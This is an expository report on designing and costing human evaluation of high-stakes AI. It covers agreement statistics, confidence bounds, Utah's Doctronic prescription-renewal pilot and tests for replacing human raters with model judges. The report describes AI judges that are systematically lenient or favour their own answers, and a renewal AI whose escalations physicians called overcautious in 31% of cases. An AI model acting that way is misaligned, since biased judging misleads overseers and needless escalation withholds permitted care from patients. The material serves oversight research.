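# Scaling human evaluation of high-stakes AI: pipeline designs, costs and validation

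## What a human evaluation pipeline is and what it costs

In human evaluation of an AI system, reviewers read the system's outputs and judge whether they are good enough. An output is a single answer, recommendation, document or conversation. In medicine, law and psychotherapy, the people judging are usually expert reviewers, who have professional training in the field. An evaluation pipeline is the whole process of getting from a large number of outputs to an estimate or a decision, including checks on the process itself. Hospitals, insurers and AI companies need these pipelines because an AI system can produce far more outputs in a day than qualified people can read.

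The obvious alternative to human evaluation is a model judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person or alongside one. It is cheap and works well on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published comparisons, collected 13 studies that correlated model scores with expert scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the low ones were mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical text that experts score on several dimensions at once. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends keeping physicians as the reference and validating a judge separately on each criterion.

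The direction of a model judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and two clinicians rated whether each of the same 50 answers dealt properly with missing facts. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. One judge passed 16 answers that the clinician had failed and failed only one that the clinician had passed; for the most balanced judge, those counts were 10 and 4. The sample is small, but if the judges share a lenient bias, adding more of them does not remove it, and the AI being evaluated will look safer than it is. So even a team that uses a model for most of its rating needs people to supply reference ratings, which the team treats as correct when it checks the model judge.

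### Estimating, catching and comparing

People use the word "review" for three tasks that call for different samples and different timing.

Estimating means finding the failure rate, the share of all outputs that are unacceptable according to the reference rating. It requires a random sample of outputs, which reviewers can read later, for example the following week.

Catching means stopping a particular bad output before a pharmacy fills the prescription or a patient follows the advice. A team that reviews a random 5% of outputs catches only about 5% of the bad ones. It can catch more by reviewing the outputs that look risky, but those don't represent all outputs. If reviewers find errors in a fifth of the risky-looking ones, the team can't take that as the overall failure rate.

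Lovejoy (2025), in *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale*, similarly distinguishes between choosing which cases a clinician should review and working out how well the system did on the rest. Lovejoy is a doctor turned engineer at Anterior, a company whose software helps US health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment request or send it to a clinician. One of his examples shows why catching errors takes expertise. An insurer's guideline asked whether the patient had had a brain MRI "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. The AI found a real scan with lesions consistent with the disease and answered yes. The answer was wrong because "suspicious" in that guideline means unconfirmed, and the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis.

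In a comparison, reviewers decide which of two systems is better, often by looking at both answers side by side. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers to questions that matched their specialties, without knowing which system wrote which answer. The systems were three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 came last at minus 21.1. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. It still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. These results don't measure how many of OpenEvidence's answers would harm a patient, because a system can rank first among four and still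 be unsafe.

Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models judge the same comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the rest differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20, where 1 is an identical order). Pooling the three models into a jury gave a correlation of −0.07.

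### The stages of a pipeline

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi et al., 2026) examines whether chatbots used for mental-health support help people think through their problems or do the thinking for them. It is a convenient example because it documents and prices nearly every step of its evaluation.

The first step is choosing which outputs people will review. The team had five language models respond to clients' messages from 1,576 human counselling conversations, producing 42,230 responses. Reviewers rated 4,100 of them, so coverage (the share of outputs that a person reviews) was about 10%.

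The next step is to write the raters' instructions, which three clinical experts did in a manual with 20 attributes, each with scoring anchors. The attributes include whether the response pushes a solution, whether it asks an open or a closed question, and whether it validates something harmful. Other people carried out the main rating. This tests the manual, because they have to apply it without having taken part in the experts' discussions of what it means.

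The team then recruited and trained seven graduate students in clinical psychology. The students rated a small calibration set, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and rated again, while the team compared each of them with the experts. Six improved by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got worse and had the lowest overall agreement, at 69.5%, and the team dropped that student before the main phase.

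During rating, reviewers scored each response and highlighted the words that justified the score. Highlighting takes time, but it lets someone else audit the judgment later. Anterior's tool, which has a similar purpose, shows the medical record and the guideline next to the question so that the clinician doesn't have to scroll. A clinician who marks an answer wrong also writes down why, and the company turns those critiques into reference answers for testing later versions of the software.

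Reviewers will disagree, so the pipeline needs a rule for combining their judgments. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language researchers run human evaluations, found that majority vote was the most common rule (38% of the papers that named one), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion until consensus (17%). The choice matters where errors do serious harm. Averaging "safe" with "dangerous" gives a middling score that neither reviewer agrees with, and a majority vote can overrule the only reviewer who noticed a drug interaction. Whether a second or third opinion is worth paying for depends on the task and on who the reviewers are.

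The last two stages are estimating a failure rate or a ranking from the ratings, with a margin of error, and checking whether the ratings can be trusted. Badawi and colleagues report that the six remaining reviewers matched the experts on 78.8% of ratings and one another on 75.6%. These figures are somewhat higher than exact matching would give, because the researchers merged neighbouring scores for six of the 20 attributes.

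### The cost equation

The running cost of a pipeline is a product of five numbers, with set-up on top:

cost = (outputs × coverage × reviewers per output × time per review × hourly rate) + set-up

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and a team reviews 500 of them, leaving 95% unread. Two reviewers rate each sampled output, each review takes six minutes, and reviewers are paid $150 an hour. The 1,000 daily reviews then take 100 hours and cost $15,000. If a reviewer can rate carefully for six hours a day, the team needs 17 reviewers.

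At fixed coverage, the number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to volume. Lovejoy illustrates this from Anterior's point of view, using assumed numbers. If a clinician can complete 100 reviews a day, reviewing half of 1,000 daily decisions takes five clinicians. At 10,000 decisions, the same coverage takes 50, more people than Anterior employed at the time. Cutting coverage to 5% reduces the number to five, but it returns to 50 when volume reaches 100,000. Lovejoy also says that an unnamed competitor hired more than 800 nurses for review, while Anterior handles tens of thousands of cases with fewer than ten clinical experts. He gives no time period for those cases, so the figures can't be used to compare productivity.

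How much this growth matters depends on what the reviews are for. A team that only wants to estimate the failure rate can review a smaller share of outputs as volume rises, because precision depends on the size of the random sample and hardly at all on its share of the total. For example, 500 random reviews estimate the failure rate of a system with 100,000 daily outputs about as precisely as that of a system with 10,000. But if a team relies on reviewers to catch bad outputs, reviewing a smaller share lets more of them through, unless something cheaper than a clinician can pick out the cases worth reading.

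Set-up costs are easy to underestimate. Badawi and colleagues spent 218 hours and $10,528 on human evaluation: $2,500 on expert calibration and the manual, $1,500 on training the reviewers, and $6,528 on 163 hours of main rating. Set-up therefore took 38% of the money and a quarter of the hours. Its share would shrink in a longer project (to about 6% of the money with ten times as much main rating), but the team would have to spend some of that money again whenever it changed the manual or took on new reviewers.

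The main phase of the counselling study works out at $40 an hour and roughly two minutes per judgment, which is quick for a task with 15 scores and flags per response plus highlighting. Trainees cost less than specialists. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026), which presents a method for choosing which outputs experts should rate, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, and at the five minutes per rating the paper assumes, one judgment costs almost $42, compared with about $1.33 in the main phase of the counselling study.

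Other published figures fall in between or measure slower work. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, physicians received about 860,000 yen for 80 cases. The plan allowed 30 minutes to write each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers to check it. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an output. Each accepted rubric cost $29.50, compared with two cents for each one written by a language model. In *MythTriage* (2025), clinical experts took three minutes per video to label videos for myths about opioid addiction. At that rate, one expert would need about 8,200 hours to label the full set of 164,085 videos. The paper uses the US minimum wage to estimate a lower bound of about $59,500; at $150 an hour, the cost would be $1.2 million.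 The videos were not AI outputs, but the same calculation applies to labelling AI outputs.

| Source | Work | Time per item | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | Rating a counselling response | about 2 minutes | about $40 |
| Feng and colleagues | Comparing two clinical answers | 127 seconds (median) | not reported |
| *MythTriage* | Labelling a video | 3 minutes | $7.25 (assumed floor) |
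| Unell and colleagues | Rating medical text | 5 minutes (assumed) | up to $500 |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Writing a rubric | 17.7 minutes (mean) | $100 (assumed) |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Writing and double-checking a case | 60 minutes (planned) | about 10,750 yen |

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same rating. It is the easiest check on a pipeline, but it is badly misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95% of outputs and fail 5% at random, without reading them. Both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the outputs and both would fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Out of 10,000 outputs, each would fail 500, but they would have only about 25 of those failures in common.

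Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the agreement the team observed and *p*ₑ for the agreement it would expect by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each rating. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two careless reviewers have *p*ₒ = *p*ₑ = 0.905, so their kappa is 0. Two reviewers who do read the outputs might both pass 930 out of 1,000, both fail 30, and each fail another 20 that the other passed. Their raw agreement is 96%, only 5.5 percentage points higher than the careless pair's, but their kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or 0.58. That is "moderate" on the conventional scale, where 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

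Lovejoy reports in a talk that Anterior's AI reviews agree with its human ones 94% of the time, while human reviewers agree with each other 95% of the time. The AI may be on par with the human reviewers, but agreement this high could also arise by chance. The talk does not give the share of cases that reviewers passed, and two raters who each passed 97% of cases at random would agree on 94.2% of them.

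Weighted kappa measures agreement on an ordered scale, giving partial credit for near misses. Badawi and colleagues report averages of 0.65 and 0.67 between their reviewers and the experts for two groups of attributes, which counts as substantial agreement. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed with one another 74% to 77% of the time, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer. Feng and colleagues describe the four higher values as moderate to high, but the usual label for them is fair. This low agreement does not invalidate the ranking, because random differences between physicians average out over 1,156 comparisons. However, one physician's verdict on one pair of answers is weak evidence, and catching a bad output often depends on a single verdict.

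When nearly all outputs fall into one category, *p*ₑ is close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the two independent clinicians reached a kappa of only 0.47, which the paper attributes partly to the lopsided mix of ratings. As evidence, it reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to the mix, but AC1 was only slightly higher at 0.50, so most of the clinicians' disagreement looks real. A practical solution is to publish the full table of who passed and failed what, so that readers can compute any of these statistics.

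Where reviewers give numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It treats a score as the sum of an overall mean, the true quality of the output, the reviewer's general harshness, and noise, and it asks how much of the variation comes from quality. If σ²_q is the variance between outputs and σ²_e the variance of the noise, the version that Unell and colleagues use is

ICC = σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_e / *k*)

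where *k* is the number of reviewers whose scores the team averages. With equal amounts of true variation and noise, a single reviewer has an intraclass correlation of 0.50, the average of two has 0.67 and the average of five has 0.83. A paper that reports only the value for the average can therefore make its individual reviewers look steadier than they are. This version also ignores harshness: a reviewer who always scores one point lower than a colleague loses nothing. If a score below some cut-off blocks an output, that one point matters, and the team should use the "absolute agreement" version, which counts it as error.

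### What a clean sample proves

Even when reviewers agree perfectly, their estimate of the failure rate is uncertain because they have seen only a sample of outputs. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If reviewers find 25 failures in 500 randomly chosen outputs, the estimate is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.1% to 6.9%. Reviewing four times as many outputs would cut the interval's width by about half.

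When reviewers find no failures, the textbook formula for that interval gives a width of zero, which would mean that the system never fails. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn outputs are all acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even if all 500 outputs that the example team reviews in a day are acceptable, the system could still be failing on 0.6% of its outputs, which is 60 a day.

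A team needs about 3,000 reviews with no failures to bound a failure rate at 1 in 1,000. At ten minutes per review and one reviewer per output, that takes 500 hours and costs $75,000 at $150 an hour. If one of the 3,000 reviews finds a failure, the bound no longer holds, and the team needs about 4,700 reviews in total, with no second failure, to restore it. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reviews with no failures, or 5,000 hours. Lovejoy illustrates his problem with the same two rates, which amount to 100 and 10 bad decisions a day in a system that handles 100,000 cases daily.

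The rule also holds only if the sample is random, the system does not change during the review, and reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only 80% of failures, the limit after 3,000 clean reviews is 1 in 800. Reviewers who wrongly fail 1% of good outputs will report about 30 failures in 3,000 even if the system is perfect, so at these rates someone has to recheck every reported failure. These numbers are why several designs have a model judge rate everything and use the human sample to correct its ratings.

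### How well studies document their methods

Readers can apply these checks only if a study reports the necessary details. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer pieces of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 items that another team would need to repeat the evaluation, and counted any mention of an item, adequate or not. The median paper reported seven items, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

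Almost every paper named the qualities it had evaluated (98%), and most gave the number of outputs (85%) and of reviewers (77%). Fewer included the instructions to reviewers (52%), a measure of agreement between reviewers (46%), a rule for settling disagreements (31%) or a quality-control procedure (22%). About 10% gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval. None used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many outputs were needed to detect a difference of a given size.

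Few of these language-research papers are about medicine, and a team may well have trained its reviewers without saying so. But the evaluations were also small, with a median of three reviewers and 170 outputs among the papers that gave numbers. Even if all 170 outputs were flawless, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%, or about 176 bad outputs a day from the system in the cost example.

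## Reviewing everything first, then less: Utah's AI prescription renewals

A team that can't afford to have people check every output forever can check them all at the start, then review fewer as evidence of safety builds up. Utah is testing this approach on prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, a telehealth company, to use an AI system to renew about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The launch announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the US to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

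A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

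*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals, and relaxed parts of the state's telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline physicians who put their names to the AI's renewals without dealing with the patient. In return, Doctronic accepted a fixed drug list, staged physician review and monthly reports to the state. It must tell patients they are dealing with an AI, and any patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

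### The review schedule

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. The signed agreement sets no deadline for those reviews. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every decision.

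Reports also differ on the length of phase one. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 renewals per drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the figure as the first 250 patients. The signed agreement says 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the agreement, they need 2,250 prescriptions in total to leave phase one. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

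The agreement names three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests that the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The state's AI office must approve the move to phase two, but none of the benchmarks has a pass mark, so it is unclear from the agreement what result would prevent the move.

Utah has set firmer conditions for newer pilots in which an AI can start a treatment, such as a cream for mild acne. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must block an automated decision. Later sampling covers at least 10% of volume, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full review. The Doctronic agreement has no automatic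 return to full review.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. According to the data sheet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

Press accounts give both 91% and 97% for physicians' agreement with the AI's recommended renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered.

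The 97% figure is inflated because the second physicians read only the cases to which the first had objected, so they could turn an objection into an approval but never the reverse. Suppose they had read every case and had also asked for more information in 9% of them. They agreed with the first physicians' objections in 3% of all cases, so their other objections, in 6% of cases, would have been to renewals that the first physicians had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85% of the renewals. Doctronic would pass or fail the 95% rule for the newer pilots depending on which agreement figure the state used.

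The percentages also allow a reconstruction of the full table of agreement. For every 1,000 requests, treating "overcautious" as meaning that the physician would have renewed:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is 85%, with a kappa of 0.61, just inside the "substantial" range. The right-hand column is more worrying, because the AI would have renewed 65 of the 258 requests on which physicians wanted more information, or one in four. Most of these were probably not dangerous. Second physicians sided with the AI on about two thirds of them, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example of what reviewers wanted. But in phase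 two, all 65 would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample contained 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 91% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, with none above "minor-to-moderate". In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but gave no figures.

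### What a clean record would leave open

If physicians find no serious errors in the 250 cases of phase one, the rule of three still allows a serious error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. If they find none in phase two either, the combined 1,250 cases lower the limit to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. Both limits are too low under the original count, which was by patients. The AI escalates 28% of requests, so 250 patients produce only about 180 recommended renewals, and the limit for those is 1.7%.

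The limits also describe an average over all the drugs. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients give an average of 1.3 cases per drug, and common drugs such as statins will take up much of the sample. A blood thinner that fewer people take might not appear at all. Counting by medication group helps, but the limit within each group is still 1.2%, and a group can mix safe drugs with risky ones. The state has dealt with some of this risk by removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, from the list.

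Physicians can also miss errors because they are working from the same information as the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record may contain but a Surescripts record may not: kidney function, blood-pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a discharge summary showing that a hospital stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention one of these and the AI doesn't ask, the physician may approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it, and their agreement will count as a success. The patient's usual doctor might have noticed the problem, but according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to the renewal.

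The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they decline. The state considered making one of the two compulsory but judged the extra safety modest, partly because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the laboratory checks the same memo proposes for some drugs still on the list. Doctronic would need current laboratory values before releasing certain blood thinners, and patients would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

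Review can miss harms that appear later. A renewal can look reasonable on the day but keep a patient on a drug that is slowly damaging their kidneys, which only follow-up of patient outcomes would show. Review can also miss patients who lie to the system, and a few hundred ordinary requests provide little evidence of how serious that risk is. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users.

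The system may also change after physicians have checked it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to its overcautious escalations. That would help patients whom the AI had sent to a physician unnecessarily. But the new version would also approve cases that the earlier version had escalated, and the earlier version's clean record on renewals would not include such cases.

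Phase three includes too few reviews to detect such a change quickly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update makes 1% of them seriously wrong. A 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all ten bad renewals in a given month, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. Collecting another 1,250 reviews, enough to restore the 0.24% limit for the new version, would take one to two years. It is also unclear whether the sample will be random, because the term in the agreement is "structured", while the state has since described the sample as random.

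### Automation bias and the choice of reviewers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes physicians less likely to recognise a serious error when they read one.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

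Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with a language model, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. The advice was sound for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

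Neither task closely resembles a prescription renewal, so the size of the effect in Utah could be quite different, but the conditions for it are present. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes physicians reviewing and approving AI-generated renewals, so they presumably see the AI's recommendation when they decide. Neither that letter nor the agreement provides for hiding it. The physicians objected to 9% of renewals, so they were not approving everything, but that rate does not show how many errors they missed. If they miss half of the serious ones, the limits after clean phases double, to 2.4% and 0.48%.

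Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers who produced the May data were Doctronic's own physicians. The company benefits when they agree with its AI, because agreement is one of the benchmarks for reducing review. There is no evidence that this influenced them, but a regulator deciding whether to relax supervision shouldn't have to depend on the company's staff for its main measurement. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, which includes outside validation of Doctronic's reported data.

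Blind review would deal with the anchoring. The physician would read the patient's answers and prescription history, record a decision, and only then see the AI's recommendation. A physician who had overlooked a drug interaction could still use the AI's advice to change the decision before the prescription went out. The state would get both the initial and final decisions, and could see how often the AI had changed a physician's mind, for better or worse.

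The cost would be modest at this scale. If approving a recommendation takes three minutes, deciding from scratch takes six, and physicians cost $150 an hour, reviewing 1,250 cases would cost about $9,400 with the recommendation visible and $18,750 blind. If physicians disagreed with the AI on 15% of cases, as in the May results, a third opinion on each disagreement would add about $2,800. The state could hire physicians with no connection to Doctronic for this work. For about $12,000 more, it would get much stronger evidence than the existing reviews provide.

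Blinding doesn't help with missing information, because the AI still chooses the questions and the physician still reads its record of the answers. To find what the AI missed, a physician would have to interview some of the patients again. At the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit, repeating the interview for 250 patients would cost $9,750. A cheaper check is to slip cases with known errors into the review queue and count how many the physicians catch.

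### The dispute over reducing review

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

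The state refused the next day, arguing mainly that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. That is a fair defence of phase one, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when renewals go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them first. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, backed the board in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

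In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By then the state and the board had set up a joint working group. Utah expanded the wider programme in October. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Stevens (2026) describes new pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. New proposals must now also pass review by outside evaluators. Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October, and its pilot can continue only if the state grants an extension.

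The economic case for reducing review is strong. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, while three minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour costs $7.50. The company's founders argue that computing costs fall roughly tenfold every five years, while physicians' time does not get cheaper in the same way. If a physician must review every renewal, the AI may save some physician time but can't serve many more patients than physicians already do.

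Patients who can't get a renewal can also be harmed. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. It also says that ordinary renewals often receive little scrutiny. Clinicians approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. It would therefore be unfair to compare the AI with an ideal physician who studies the whole record. But the memo concedes that the comparison with emergency care has limits, because clinicians there can examine the patient and missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

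Each extra review also adds less than the one before. Going from 250 to 500 clean cases lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.2% to 0.6%, while going from 1,000 to 1,250 lowers it only from 0.30% to 0.24%. Reviewing a smaller share of cases is therefore eventually enough to estimate the failure rate.

For catching errors, though, the schedule moves too fast. Phase two still reviews every renewal, but under the original terms, physicians stopped checking them before they reached the pharmacy at patient 251. At that point, even a perfect record could not rule out a serious error in about one of every 80 cases. A physician who finds a dangerous renewal the following week can phone the patient, who may already have taken several doses. That risk may be acceptable for a skin cream, but for a blood thinner it would be safer to keep requiring a physician's approval before dispensing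 until the evidence for that drug is much stronger. The state's memo proposes a partial safeguard for patients taking one of three such drugs. Any warning sign would send their request to a physician, and they would see a physician at around 90 days.

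## Letting a model judge rate everything and people rate a sample

In the last phase of Utah's plan, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals and nobody would check the rest. A model judge could rate every renewal for very little money. Many teams that use a judge start by comparing its ratings with people's on a small set of outputs and, if agreement looks high, leave the rest of the rating to the judge. More cautious teams keep people involved permanently. The judge rates every output, people rate a random sample, and the final estimate combines both sets of ratings.

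### Tests for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a judge can take over. At least three reviewers and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 outputs. The team then sets aside one reviewer at a time and checks who matches the remaining reviewers better, the judge or the reviewer it set aside. It calculates two shares:

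- *J*, the share of outputs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the reviewer does
- *R*, the share on which the reviewer matches the others at least as well as the judge does

Ties count towards both. The judge beats the reviewer if *J* is significantly greater than *R* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower price. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert reviewers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The team corrects for running several tests at once and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

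A pass means that, on outputs like those in the test, the judge reflects the group's view about as well as one more reviewer of the same kind, after an allowance for the judge's lower price, but the judge may still get the failure rate wrong.

Passing also depends heavily on the criterion. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models in the study passed with some form of prompt. But on images of skin lesions, the models passed for colour and struggled with shape, such as an irregular border. When they rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine criteria. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain and criterion. They also warn that comparing a judge with careless reviewers can make the judge look good, so teams should publish how well their reviewers agree with one another.

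The allowance for price is dangerous when failures are rare. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 outputs, five of which are failures, and the judge passes all 100. The judge ties with each expert on 95 outputs and loses on five, so *J* is 0.95 and *R* is 1. The gap of 0.05 is well within the 0.2 allowance for experts, so the judge counts as beating all three even though it caught none of the five failures.

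Something similar happened in the study with a dataset of summaries, where reviewers gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test on that criterion because it also gave mostly top scores, although its correlation with reviewers across the whole dataset was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare ratings. A team looking for rare failures should use that version and choose ε based on both the harm a missed failure can do and the cost of an expert.

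The original test needs the same reviewers to rate every output, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of outputs, picks several human ratings for each (three, for example), and swaps one of them for the judge's. The judge passes the test if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%. Disagreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. In the example above, the judge that passes everything would fail this version, because the experts agree perfectly and a 10% increase on zero disagreement is still zero.

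Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The models passed the test for replacing human raters in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. So replacing people with a model is sometimes justified, but a team can't assume it is for a new task.

### What high agreement leaves out

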